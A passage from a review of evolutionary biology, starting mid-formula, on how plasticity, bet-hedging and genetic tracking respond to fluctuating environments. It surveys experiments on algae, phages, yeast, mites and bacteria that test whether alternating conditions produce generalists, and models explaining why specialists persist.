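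[1 + ln(ΔT/2)] / T.

If Δ is 1 per hour, a sensor is worth having if it lowers the growth rate by at most 0.26 per hour when environments last 10 hours, 0.049 when they last 100 and 0.007 when they last 1,000. A sensor is worth more when the next environment is uncertain. With four equally likely possibilities, the limit for 100-hour environments rises from 0.049 to 0.063 per hour.

Kussell and Leibler also found that the best random switching rates match the environment. If conditions last 100 hours on average, a cell should have about a 1 per cent chance of switching each hour. *Bacterial growth* (2018) describes a supporting experiment by Acar and colleagues with two strains of yeast. The fast-switching strain grew better on average when the two conditions lasted 20 and 37 hours, and the slow-switching strain grew better when each lasted 96 hours. The match is approximate because Kussell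 and Leibler assumed that the mix of phenotypes has time to settle between changes. In *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017), when the environment changes at intermediate speeds, the best switching rate is slightly higher than the rate of environmental change.

Part of the apparent conflict with Botero and colleagues comes from how the models treat inheritance. In Botero and colleagues' mixtures, each animal gets a random phenotype at birth, independently of its parent's. Kussell and Leibler's cells usually inherit their parent's phenotype, so after the environment changes, natural selection multiplies the right type over many generations. This resembles adaptive tracking with a steady supply of useful mutants, and Botero and colleagues also found tracking in slowly changing environments with poor cues.

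How common each condition is also matters. Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, split long-term growth into the part an organism could achieve without following the environment and the part that following it adds. Suppose growth is 1 when the phenotype matches the environment and 0 otherwise, and that an organism that follows the environment matches it 90 per cent of the time in each of two environments. If the environments are equally common, following them raises growth from 0.5 to 0.9. If one environment occurs 90 per cent of the time, a specialist on it also achieves 0.9 without responding to changes.

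### Can several responses evolve together?

Botero and colleagues varied speed and predictability independently, but in nature the two are often linked. An organism whose only cue is the environment it develops in can rely on that cue when conditions change slowly. Fast change can also be predictable if it is regular. In an example from *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009), the environment switches between two states with a fixed probability each generation. Parents should produce offspring suited to the current environment when this probability is below 2/7, and should produce offspring suited to the other one when it is above 5/7. Between these values a mixture is best, and at 1/2 the current environment gives no information about the next one.

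Tufto's model includes this link between speed and predictability. Conditions drift at random, and selection acts a fraction of a generation after development, so slow change makes both plasticity and adaptive tracking more effective, and the two evolve together. With typical values for genetic variation and the strength of selection, plasticity accounts for about 91 per cent of the adjustment to slow change and genetic change for 9 per cent. The model rarely produces the combination of slow change and useless cues in which Botero and colleagues found pure tracking.

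Plasticity also reduces the benefit of hedging, because offspring need to vary only if a large mismatch remains after the organism has responded to its cue. In the earlier example, the best breeding date had a standard deviation of 5 days, and without a cue, offspring did best when their dates had a standard deviation of 4 days. A moderately good cue, with a correlation of 0.6 with the best date, leaves a standard deviation of 4 days unexplained, so the organism should be plastic but also hedge, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 days. If the correlation is 0.8 or more, it should not hedge.

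In Tufto's results, hedging evolves only when conditions stay similar for less than two or three generations, while Botero and colleagues found mixtures even with 100 generations per cycle. The supply of genetic variation probably explains much of the difference. Tufto assumes that many genes already vary in the population, so the population can track fairly rapid change. Botero and colleagues' populations were genetically almost uniform and needed new mutations to adapt.

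Field evidence suggests that plasticity and genetic change can act together. Tufto cites a study of red squirrels in which plasticity advanced the breeding date by 3.7 days per generation and genetic change by 0.8 days. In a review of plant responses to climate change, both contributed significantly in 26 of 38 studies, although 17 of the studies compared different places instead of following one population through time. Plasticity contributed in all 18 bird studies that tested for it.

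Responses can also overlap when conditions vary across space. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* (Scheiner and Holt, 2012) simulated 50 linked populations along an environmental gradient. Genetic differences between places typically evolved first and were then replaced by plasticity, but some outcomes combined the two. When conditions also varied over time and individuals dispersed before selection, reaction norms became much steeper than the optimum. Scheiner and Holt interpret this as a form of bet-hedging, because overreacting to small differences spreads out the phenotypes. Tufto attributes the steep slopes to the model having no other way to produce random variation. When Scheiner later added separate genes for random variation, the slopes became shallower.

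Joschinski and Bonte, in *Trans-generational plasticity and bet-hedging*, treat plasticity and bet-hedging as ends of one scale. Suppose half of all years are wet. A plant is fully plastic if all its seeds germinate in wet years and none in dry ones, and a pure hedger if half germinate every year. If 80 per cent germinate in wet years and 20 per cent in dry ones, 36 per cent of the variance in germination is between the two kinds of year and 64 per cent is within them. For a yes-or-no trait like this, the sharp regions on Botero and colleagues' map could give way to a gradual change in the shape of the reaction norm.

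### A direct test in algae

Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, tested the effect of predictability on *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that tolerates a wide range of salinity. For about 500 generations they changed the salinity of 32 lines twice a week and kept four others at constant salinity. The 32 lines had the same long-term average salinity and variance but differed in how strongly each salinity was correlated with the one before, with target correlations of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The square of the correlation measures predictability, so −0.5 and 0.5 are equally predictable, although the jumps are larger at −0.5.

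Leung and colleagues then moved samples of each line to low and high salinity and measured the size, internal complexity and chlorophyll content of individual cells for ten days. As theory predicts, lines from less predictable environments had evolved less plasticity, meaning that their cells differed less between the two salinities. By day ten, predictability explained 62 per cent of the variation in plasticity between lines. Predictability's effect on plasticity explained only 1.5 per cent of the total variation among cells, compared with 20.5 per cent for salinity itself, so evolution had changed the cells' response to salinity but left it substantial.

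Lines with correlations of −0.5 and 0.5 had similar plasticity, which suggests that predictability mattered more than the size of the jumps. The constant lines were about as plastic as those from highly predictable environments. Responding to misleading cues therefore seems to have reduced fitness more than maintaining plasticity did, though four lines are a small sample. The effect of predictability was also absent on days three and four, when growth was fastest. The experiment did not test Botero and colleagues' tipping points, because no line had to adapt to a new pattern of change.

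In *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability*, Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern inside the cells of nine of the lines. Between low and high salinity, 4,086 gene transcripts changed in abundance in lines from the most predictable environments, compared with 2,638 in lines from the least predictable. The evidence was weaker for DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that can affect gene activity.

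Another trait in the same species showed the opposite pattern. In *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity*, Rescan, Leurs and colleagues (2022) measured glycerol, which protects the cells against salt, in eight populations after about 200 generations. Glycerol was more plastic in populations from less predictable environments, mainly because they made more of it at medium and high salinity. Sudden moves from low to high salinity killed up to half the cells, so extra glycerol may be worth making when the next salinity is uncertain. The standard prediction also applies to traits that an organism fixes during development, whereas glycerol keeps adjusting. For traits that keep adjusting, one model predicts that predictability affects plasticity only if plasticity itself lowers fitness.

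Results from other systems are mixed. *Magnitude and predictability of pH fluctuations shape plastic responses to ocean acidification* (2020) compared two populations of Mediterranean mussels and found that gene expression was less plastic in the one from a habitat with large, unpredictable swings in acidity. With only two populations, other differences between the habitats could explain the result. *Phenotypic plasticity is not affected by experimental evolution* (Manenti, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2015) compared constant, predictable and unpredictable temperatures and found no effect on plasticity.

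## Do populations kept in changing conditions evolve into generalists?

Many populations kept in changing conditions become more generalist than their ancestors. Some of these match specialists in every condition and others only reach a compromise, while a few populations specialise or die out instead. Leung and colleagues measured how flexible their algae became, but many other researchers have taken the simpler approach of measuring how well a population performs in each of the conditions it has lived through. Their experiments test the prediction that environmental change from one generation to the next favours generalists.

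### How the experiments work

Researchers start many populations from the same stock. Some live in condition A throughout, some in condition B, and some alternate between the two. After dozens or hundreds of generations, they test every population in both conditions, often by competing it against the ancestor or a marked reference strain. Each regime needs several replicate populations because useful mutations appear in a random order, and a single population might become a generalist or a specialist by chance.

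Studies differ in what they count as a generalist. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, use the term for a strain that grows significantly faster than its starting strain at both test temperatures. Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021), in *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, expect a true generalist to keep growing on both food plants for many generations. A stricter test is to compare populations kept in alternating conditions with the specialists that evolved in each constant condition.

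Suppose that an ancestor leaves 10 offspring in either of two conditions. Specialists evolve to leave 20 in their own condition and 8 in the other, while a population kept in alternating conditions evolves to leave 13 in each. This generalist population does better than its ancestor in both conditions, but much worse than each specialist in that specialist's own condition, and its arithmetic mean of 13 is below the specialists' 14. If the conditions alternate between generations, however, selection favours the generalist because its geometric mean of 13 is higher than the specialists' 12.6. An experiment can therefore find a disadvantage to being a generalist even when it is the winning strategy.

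### Populations that became good at both

One of the clearest positive results came in 2000 from Paul Turner and Santiago Elena's experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. For 100 generations, they grew four populations on human (HeLa) cells, four on dog kidney (MDCK) cells and four on the two alternately. Remold said in a talk that the single-host lines did well only on their own cells, while the alternating lines matched them on both. In *Evolutionary genomics of host adaptation in vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV)*, Remold, Rambaut and Turner (2008) studied how the viruses' genomes had changed.

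In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014), Condon, Cooper and colleagues kept 20 populations of fruit flies for three years at temperatures that were constant, varied from place to place or varied over time. They counted the eggs that flies from each population laid at eight temperatures. Flies from populations whose temperature had varied over time laid more eggs than the others at all eight. Lynch and Gabriel's model cannot produce this result, because in it a broader curve always has a lower peak.

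In the other two regimes, Condon and colleagues were surprised to find that constant temperatures did not produce specialists and that variation between places did not produce generalists. The second result does fit Lynch and Gabriel's model.

Experiments on single-celled organisms have also produced generalists with no obvious disadvantage. *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a meta-analysis of selection experiments, describes work in which Duncan and colleagues exposed *Paramecium* to random daily changes between high and low temperatures. The populations evolved to perform at least as well as the high- and low-temperature specialists. Ketola and colleagues (2013) reported similar results in the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. Their generalists also coped better with unfamiliar stresses, but they were less virulent and less invasive, a loss that measuring only growth at different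 temperatures would have missed.

In *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017) exposed the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to uranium, to salt, or to the two in alternate generations. Each regime had six populations of 500 worms, bred from a mixture of 16 wild strains. Both pollutants initially cut fertility by about 60 per cent.

After 18 generations, Dutilleul and colleagues moved worms from every regime into both pollutants and waited three more generations before measuring them, so that the parents' experience would not affect the results. In both pollutants, the alternating worms were at least as fit as the worms from constant uranium or constant salt, although the researchers had expected alternation to cause an extra loss of fitness. The populations that adapted to pollution did worse in clean conditions than worms that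 had always lived there.

Reboud and Bell's 1997 experiment, which grew the alga *Chlamydomonas* in light and in darkness, is harder to classify. Laska and colleagues cite it as confirming that variable environments select for generalists. *Effective specialist or jack of all trades* (Skoracka, Laska and colleagues, 2022) lists it both as supporting this prediction and as giving no clear evidence for it. Both listings may be fair, because the experiment varied conditions in space as well as in time, and theory predicts generalists mainly when conditions vary in time.

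### When replicates go different ways

Averages can hide large differences between populations with the same history. Cooper and Lenski (2010), in *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments*, kept 42 populations of bacteria on seven diets, six on each, for 2,000 generations. The table shows their average fitness on the diet they evolved on, relative to an ancestral fitness of 1.

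| Diet | Glucose and maltose | Glucose and lactose |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Other sugar only | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| Both, in alternation | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Both at once | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The alternating populations improved more than one kind of specialist and less than the other, which is consistent with a simple compromise. They were also the only groups whose six replicates clearly differed from each other in fitness on their own diet after Cooper and Lenski corrected for multiple tests. Between generations 1,000 and 2,000, the standard deviation among the glucose–maltose populations rose from 0.022 to 0.039. Among the glucose–lactose populations it fell from 0.086 to 0.062, but the earlier figure was high because one population had not yet improved at all. Without that population, the standard deviation rose from 0.012 to 0.048.

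The replicate populations grew more different over time, which suggests that the alternating conditions sent them towards different solutions. If they had all been approaching the same solution at different speeds, they should eventually have become more alike. Cooper and Lenski do not regard the divergence as proof, however.

Alternating conditions can produce generalists and specialists side by side. New, Cerulus and colleagues (2014), in *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments*, moved yeast back and forth between glucose and maltose. Yeast on glucose keeps its maltose genes switched off, so many cells stop dividing for hours after a move to maltose. In the first run, of six cycles, 11 of 12 populations evolved shorter delays. In the second, of eight cycles, all 12 did.

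Most of the isolates with shorter delays had mutations in a gene that helps the cell sense glucose. Cells with these mutations resumed growth after an average of 4.6 hours, compared with 12.7 hours for the other isolates. They also grew better through a change from glucose to galactose, which was not part of the experiment. The tradeoff was slower growth when glucose was plentiful. These generalists change state faster than their ancestor rather than keeping a single fixed phenotype, and some switch partly at random, so they combine plasticity with hedging.

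Clones from a few populations evolved in the opposite direction. They grew faster on glucose than the ancestor did and had even longer delays. About two thirds of the generations in each cycle took place on glucose, which probably explains how a glucose specialist could succeed.

Lambros and colleagues studied 24 populations of *E. coli* at temperatures that alternated between 15 and 43 °C. In 16 populations the temperature changed whenever the culture reached a set density, and in the other eight it changed at random times. The researchers then tested one clone from each population.

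Generalists were more common under regular change, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.054). At most ten of the 24 clones grew faster than their starting strain at 15 °C, so most did not become generalists. The paper's abstract reports that random change favoured specialists, but the test in the results section shows no effect of the regime on specialists (p = 0.67).

The difference may be due to the strength of selection rather than to regularity. Under the regular regimes, a culture had to grow to the set density at one temperature before it moved to the other, while under the random regime it only had to survive until the next change. Selection for growth at both temperatures was therefore stronger under the regular regimes, whether or not the bacteria could benefit from the regularity. Lambros and colleagues also kept no populations at constant temperatures, so they could not compare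 their generalists with specialists.

For two of their clones, the result depended on the testing procedure. When moved directly from 43 °C to 15 °C, these clones grew at least as well as their starting strains, but they grew worse after acclimating at 15 °C. They had apparently adapted to the sequence of temperatures, which a test at each temperature in isolation would miss.

### One mite, two pairs of plants

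Two experiments on the wheat curl mite, by Skoracka and colleagues and by Laska and colleagues, allow an unusually direct comparison because they started from the same stock, bred from 26 wild populations on wheat. One team alternated mites between wheat and barley, and the other alternated them between wheat and smooth brome, a wild grass. Both teams moved these mites to the other plant every three generations, transferring about 300 each time.

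With barley, the mites became more generalist. In a 14-day test after 45 generations, they multiplied nearly three times as much as the original stock on barley and about as much as the original stock on wheat. The next table compares them with mites that had lived on a single plant. A value of 2 means that the alternating mites left twice as many descendants as the single-plant mites.

| Test plant | Compared with barley-only mites | Compared with wheat-only mites |
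|---|---|---|
| Wheat (generation 60) | About equal | 0.58 |
| Barley (generation 60) | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| Rye (generation 60) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Brome (generation 45) | 2.4 | 24 |

The alternating mites did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own plant. On barley, the alternating mites and the specialists were still about equal at generation 45, so an experiment that stopped then would have missed the difference.

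The barley-only mites did as well on wheat as the alternating mites and better on barley, so alternation did not produce better generalists across these two plants. All the mites descended from wheat-feeding stock, and the barley-only mites seem to have kept their ability to live on wheat while adapting to barley. Alternation helped instead on rye and brome, which none of these mites had encountered during the experiment.

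When Laska and colleagues alternated wheat with brome, all 30 populations died out by generation 22. The 33 populations on brome alone died out within 15 generations, while all ten on wheat alone survived the full 39. Half of the alternating populations had died out after 7.5 generations, compared with 4.5 on brome alone, so time on wheat only delayed extinction.

The stock had more genetic variety than most such experiments begin with, so a lack of variation is not an obvious explanation. Mite numbers on brome held steady for two or three generations and began to fall only in the fourth, so the good performance of the wheat–barley mites on brome over about two generations does not show that they could live on it permanently. It does suggest that alternating with a plant they can survive on may prepare mites for a harsher plant better than alternating with the harsher plant itself.

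### Four hundred and forty-eight lineages of yeast

Most of these experiments have between four and ten populations in each regime, too few to reveal infrequent outcomes. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (Fasanello, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Each lineage carried a short DNA sequence as a barcode, so the researchers could measure the fitness of many lineages in a single culture by counting barcodes before and after about 20 generations of competition.

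Half of the lineages faced salt and half faced copper. For each chemical, three regimes kept the concentration constant at 0, 40 or 80 per cent of the level that kills the ancestral yeast. Four others alternated daily between 0 and 40 per cent, 20 and 60, 40 and 80, or 0 and 80. Each regime had 16 populations, each with two barcoded lineages.

To measure whether lineages lost performance as they broadened, Fasanello and colleagues plotted each lineage's change in fitness without the chemical against its change in fitness at 80 per cent. They drew a straight line between the average results of the specialists on those two conditions, much like the line between two specialists in Levins' fitness set. A lineage below the line has lost performance in broadening, one on the line has broadened without losing performance, and one above it has done better than any mixture of the two average specialists.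 They counted a lineage as off the line only if it was more than about 2.2 percentage points of fitness away.

| Alternating lineages | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line (compromise) | 58 of 105 (55%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| On the line (no cost) | 30 of 105 (29%) | 34 of 88 (39%) |
| Above the line (broad success) | 17 of 105 (16%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

(The article prints 82 per cent for the 46 copper lineages, which does not match its own counts.)

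Compromise was thus the most common result. The average lineage fell below the line in every alternating regime, though the shortfall was not statistically significant for salt at 40 and 80 per cent. The shortfall was smaller in regimes with more salt and larger in regimes with more copper.

A trade-off can explain the salt results. Yeast that evolved without salt became less fit at 80 per cent salt, and yeast that evolved at 80 per cent became less fit without it. The copper specialists showed no such pattern, since yeast that evolved without copper often became fitter with it, and adaptation to high copper had no clear effect on fitness without it. Yet the alternating copper lineages still fell short of the line. Fasanello and colleagues think these lineages had probably adapted more slowly and were still adapting. An alternating lineage spends only half its time in each condition, so after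 500 generations it has had less time to adapt to either one than a specialist has had to adapt to its own.

Some lineages in every alternating regime ended up above the line. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that alternating conditions can let populations evolve broadly useful combinations of mutations that they could not reach under constant conditions. The intermediate types may do worse under a constant condition, and changing conditions may reduce or remove that disadvantage.

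The counts alone do not establish this. The line joins the specialists' averages, and individual specialist lineages also varied, so some alternating lineages would fall above it by chance even if alternation had no special effect. A lineage can also be above the line without beating either specialist in that specialist's own condition. If each specialist gains 5 per cent in its own condition and loses 3 per cent in the other, a lineage that gains 3 per cent in both is clearly above the line but would lose to each specialist in that specialist's own condition. Fasanello and colleagues report that some lineages did beat specialists in their own conditions, which is stronger evidence, but the 25 lineages above the line may not all have done so.

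### Two viruses, alone and together

Organisms rarely face a changing environment without competitors. In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026) studied two phages (viruses that infect bacteria) in a host that they did not allow to evolve. Phage φ14–1 grows well at 37 °C but very poorly at 42 °C, while φLUZ19 grows well at both. For 15 days, the researchers grew the phages for eight hours a day, switching between the two temperatures daily. Six populations contained only φ14–1, six contained only φLUZ19, and six contained both. The researchers compared these populations with others that had evolved at a constant 37 or 42 °C.

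When φ14–1 evolved on its own in changing temperatures, it became an intermediate type. After four hours at 42 °C, the lines from changing temperatures were about 400 times as abundant as those from constant 37 °C, but about 1/300 as abundant as those from constant 42 °C. At 37 °C the groups did not differ, possibly because all of them had already grown as far as the culture allowed.

The same alternating schedule that produced a compromise in the other phage had a different effect on φLUZ19. The alternated φLUZ19 matched the 42 °C lines at 42 °C and the 37 °C lines at 37 °C, although each of those specialists did worse at the other's temperature. By the strict standard, it was therefore a generalist with no measured disadvantage.

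Competition changed both results. Under alternating temperatures, φ14–1 that evolved with φLUZ19 was about 2,500 times as abundant in the 42 °C test as φ14–1 that evolved alone. φLUZ19 that evolved with φ14–1 reached a lower density than φLUZ19 that evolved alone, by a factor of about seven at 37 °C and three at 42 °C. Competition had no such effect on either phage when Greenrod and colleagues evolved it at a constant temperature and tested it at that same temperature.

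A smaller supply of mutations may explain what happened to φLUZ19. Under alternating temperatures, competition cut the total number of φLUZ19 offspring during the experiment about 500-fold, and fewer offspring means fewer chances for a useful mutation. But competition also cut the number of φ14–1 offspring, about four- or fivefold, and φ14–1 adapted to heat faster. Competition must have strengthened selection on φ14–1 enough to outweigh the loss, although the experiment does not show how. An experiment on one species alone may therefore predict the wrong outcome for a community, even when the temperatures and timing are the same.

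### What separates the results

In theory, the speed at which conditions alternate affects whether generalists evolve. Greenrod and colleagues summarise earlier work in which changes at a moderate speed, relative to the length of a generation, favour generalists, while very slow and very fast changes lead to much the same adaptation as a constant environment. Most of the experiments above used moderate speeds, and within that range speed does little to explain the outcomes.

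| Experiment | Conditions | Generations before each change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutilleul and colleagues | Uranium, salt | 1 | Equal to specialists or better |
| Skoracka and colleagues | Wheat, barley | 3 | Broader, at some cost |
| Laska and colleagues | Wheat, brome | 3 | Extinction |
| Turner and Elena | Two kinds of cell | About 4 | Good on both |
| New and colleagues | Glucose, maltose | About 10 and 5 | Mostly generalists, a few specialists |
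| Fasanello and colleagues | Levels of salt or copper | About 10 | Mostly compromise |

The two mite experiments used the same schedule but had opposite results. Lambros and colleagues varied the speed of regular change within one experiment and found no significant difference in how many generalists evolved (p = 0.31). They had only eight populations at each speed, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

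Conditions that change within a few hours may select for something other than a broad tolerance curve. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) grew each species at 30 °C or under rapid changes between 20 and 40 °C. Overall, the bacteria kept under rapid changes became better at growing in them. This does not imply better growth at a steady 20 or 40 °C, as Jacob and colleagues' results with *Tetrahymena* also suggest. *Evolution uncovers a general tradeoff between recovery after heat shock and growth* reports that adaptation to brief heat shocks conflicts with growth at temperatures that stay high. A population adapted to hot spells of one length can thus be poorly adapted to those of another.

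The similarity of the conditions probably matters more. In the yeast experiment, if a regime's specialists did well at 40 per cent of the lethal dose, they also tended to do well at 80 per cent, and this held for both chemicals. Adaptation to one level carried over to the other, so a population could become good at both without much compromise. Performance at 0 per cent was negatively related to performance at 80 per cent, and lineages that alternated between those extremes of salt were more likely to lose performance. But similarity did not fully determine the outcome. The average distance from the line differed little between the salt regimes, and some lineages in every regime reached or passed it.

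The population also has to last long enough in the worse condition to adapt to it. At first φ14–1 declined at 42 °C because it didn't multiply enough to offset the tenfold dilution between days, but it recovered at 37 °C and eventually adapted. The mites declined on brome and did not recover enough during their spells on wheat. Laska and colleagues note that adaptation to a poor habitat is easier when conditions change slowly. Slower change would give a useful mutation more time to spread, but a longer spell on brome would also have killed more of their mites.

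Researchers usually choose conditions that their populations can survive. Fasanello and colleagues set their highest dose at a level that slowed the yeast without wiping it out, and Lambros and colleagues picked temperatures that were extreme but survivable for *E. coli*. Such experiments therefore probably overstate how often changing environments produce generalists in nature, where conditions can become too harsh for a population to survive.

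## Is breadth costly, and can specialists win while conditions fluctuate?

Some populations in these experiments matched specialists in every condition. If breadth sometimes doesn't reduce performance, biologists need another explanation for why specialists are so common. One possibility is that specialists improve faster. In a 2026 model, mutations with strong trade-offs can spread in a fluctuating environment even when equally good mutations without trade-offs are available.

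### Three genetic causes of specialisation

The classic explanation is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that improves performance in one environment reduces it in another. A second explanation is mutation accumulation, in which unused functions decay, as in the *Bacillus* populations that lost the ability to form spores.

The third cause is mutations that help in one environment and have no effect in another. Suppose an ancestor leaves 10 offspring on each of two foods. One descendant population acquires mutations that raise its output to 15 on food A and make no difference on food B, and another acquires mutations with the reverse effect. Each now beats the other on its own food, although neither has become worse on either food. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, credit J. D. Fry with showing that such mutations can maintain specialists if organisms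 can choose where they live.

These causes predict different patterns in a population that adapts to a single environment:

| Cause | Performance elsewhere, compared with the ancestor | Timing of any loss | Effect of a high mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic pleiotropy | Falls | Together with the gain | No extra loss for a given gain |
| Decay of unused functions | Falls | Gradual, often late | Faster loss |
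| Mutations that help in one place only | Unchanged | None | No loss |

Comparing two adapted populations is not enough to distinguish these causes. In *Are adaptation costs necessary to build up a local adaptation pattern?* (Magalhães, Blanchet and colleagues, 2009), spider mites from cucumber adapted to tomato or pepper within 15 generations. The lines showed local adaptation, meaning that their relative performance depended on the host. But the tomato line could do worse than the pepper line on pepper simply because it had not improved there. To establish a cost, researchers have to show that the tomato line became worse on pepper than its ancestor.

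### How often a real cost appears

The longest test comes from *E. coli* populations that have lived on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. In an early analysis described by Visher and Boots, Cooper and Lenski found that after 20,000 generations the bacteria had lost much of their ability to use other nutrients. Most losses came soon after the bacteria began adapting to glucose, and lines with high mutation rates had not lost more than the others. Both findings suggested antagonistic pleiotropy.

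Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth on more nutrients, followed the lines to 50,000 generations, and came to a different conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. By then the lines with high mutation rates had become specialists. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on this work, adds that growth had improved on several other nutrients, especially during the first 20,000 generations, and that a few early losses linked to selection, such as the use of maltose, later became complete. Antagonistic pleiotropy and decay therefore both contributed, and an experiment one-tenth as long would have missed most of the decay.

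The cause of the losses can also differ between environments for the same organism. According to Visher and Boots, antagonistic pleiotropy best explained the losses in Turner and Elena's virus lines adapted to one of the two cell types, and mutation accumulation best explained those in lines adapted to the other.

*Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* examined individual mutations in bacteria. It treated any change in growth of less than 5 per cent as neutral, so it could have missed small reductions in growth. It also covered only the use of different carbon sources, and trade-offs might be more common between, for example, metabolism and resistance to stress.

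A review of evolution experiments, *The emergence of performance trade-offs during local adaptation* (Bono, Smith and colleagues, 2017), found that trade-offs were more likely to evolve in uniform environments than in varied ones. Selection cannot act on the harm a mutation would cause in an environment the population never meets. Visher and Boots note that the review also found trade-offs more often when conditions varied in space than in time, and more often in longer experiments. A population that has to live through every condition is therefore the least likely to show a trade-off, which may be why several of the alternating populations described above showed none.

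Longer experiments may find more trade-offs partly because poorly adapted organisms can improve at every task at once. They are still short of the Pareto front, the set of types that cannot improve at one task without getting worse at another. In *Single nucleotide mapping of trait space reveals Pareto fronts that constrain adaptation*, Li, Petrov and Sherlock isolated thousands of adapted yeast clones and measured how well each did in different parts of the growth cycle. Their results suggest that yeast can improve in several parts of the cycle at once until it reaches the front. Satterwhite and Cooper saw a similar change over time in *E. coli*, where generalists at first adapted to several nutrients as fast as specialists did but later fell behind. A laboratory generalist that shows no trade-off may therefore still be adapting.

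Even so, a theory has to explain both why some generalists do as well as specialists in each environment and why specialists persist alongside them. Remold (2012), in *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all*, argues that explaining both requires epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. If every mutation that helped in one environment did a fixed amount of harm in others, no generalist could match the specialists. But if mutations differed only in how much they helped in each environment, specialists could keep acquiring the broadly useful ones and would not remain specialists.

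Remold illustrates the role of epistasis with two genes, A and B. In environment 1, a change to either gene is beneficial, but changing both is no better than changing one. The change to B also works well in environment 2, but the change to A does not. If a population in environment 1 happens to change A first, it becomes a specialist, and selection there no longer favours changing B. If it changes B first, it becomes a generalist without doing worse in environment 1. Two populations with the same ancestor and the same history of environments can therefore differ in breadth because their mutations arose in a different order.

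### Falling behind without a trade-off

Specialists can also stay ahead because selection works on them more consistently. For example, a mutation might raise fitness by 2 per cent on food A and have no effect on food B. Its advantage would be 2 per cent in a population that lives only on A, but would average 1 per cent in a generalist population that does half of its reproducing on each food.

The probability that a new beneficial mutation avoids being lost by chance early on is about twice its advantage, so the specialist population keeps about 4 per cent of such mutations and the generalist population 2 per cent. If the generalists are twice as numerous because they have two foods, they also produce twice as many mutations, and both populations keep about the same number. Visher and Boots explain that each mutation still takes about twice as long to spread through the generalist population.

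Harmful mutations have a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of offspring carry a new mutation that is harmful only on food A. In a large asexual population that always lives on A, selection removes these mutations quickly enough to limit the average loss of fitness to about 1 per cent. A population that lives on A half the time accumulates about twice as many, so its average loss on A is about 2 per cent. Selection would therefore not keep a generalist as good as a specialist on each food, even though such a generalist is possible in principle.

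Slow adaptation matters most when the environment keeps changing in response, as when hosts evolve resistance to their parasites. In *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020) argue that generalists are often less evolvable, meaning less able to generate useful variation. Their main evidence comes from φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Most mutations that let φ6 infect an additional host reduced its growth on the original one, but a few had almost no effect or even improved it. Specialist viruses could adapt to another new host through at least nine different mutations in several genes, while generalists had only one or two, all in one gene.

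In a mixture of the original and new hosts, the specialists also adapted faster to the original host. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet explicitly tested how breadth affects evolvability. The φ6 results come from large populations with high mutation rates, and smaller populations may be limited more by harmful mutations than by slow improvement.

A lineage's access to further beneficial mutations can matter more than its current fitness. Bono and colleagues describe an experiment in which the *E. coli* lineages carrying two mutations that eventually spread through the population were less fit than their rivals at generation 500. They overtook those rivals over the next 883 generations because their version of one gene made later mutations beneficial. The same mutations did little for the rivals, which had a slightly different version of that gene.

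### How a trade-off can help a mutation to take over

McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, found that specialist mutations can gain this kind of advantage even when specialists and generalists have the same later mutations available. They modelled a large asexual population in an environment that switches between two states, each lasting τ generations. Each mutation has an average effect on fitness and a trade-off, Δs, which is half the difference between its effects in the two states. Fitness is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the average effect corresponds to the geometric mean.

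A generalist mutation might add 0.03 in both states. A specialist mutation with the same average and a Δs of 0.1 adds 0.13 in its favoured state and subtracts 0.07 in the other. The two are equally good under the geometric mean rule used in the earlier sections. But in simulations of 10 billion individuals with 100 generations in each state, specialist mutations with strong trade-offs were about 10 to 100 times as likely as generalist mutations to take over the population. These mutations took several environmental cycles to spread, so a single favourable period does not explain their success.

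In a small population, a beneficial mutation usually spreads before the next one appears. In a very large one, many beneficial mutations arise at once in different individuals, and without sexual reproduction they cannot combine in one genome. The rest of the population therefore improves while any given mutant is spreading, and the mutant's descendants will eventually fall behind unless some of them acquire further beneficial mutations.

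Let x be a lineage's fitness relative to the rest of the population, s the benefit of its next mutation, v the rate at which the population's average fitness rises, and T the number of generations until that next mutation becomes established. The lineage's new relative fitness is

x + s − vT.

If s is 0.03 and v is 0.0005 per generation, the lineage gains ground when its next mutation becomes established within 60 generations and loses ground when it takes longer.

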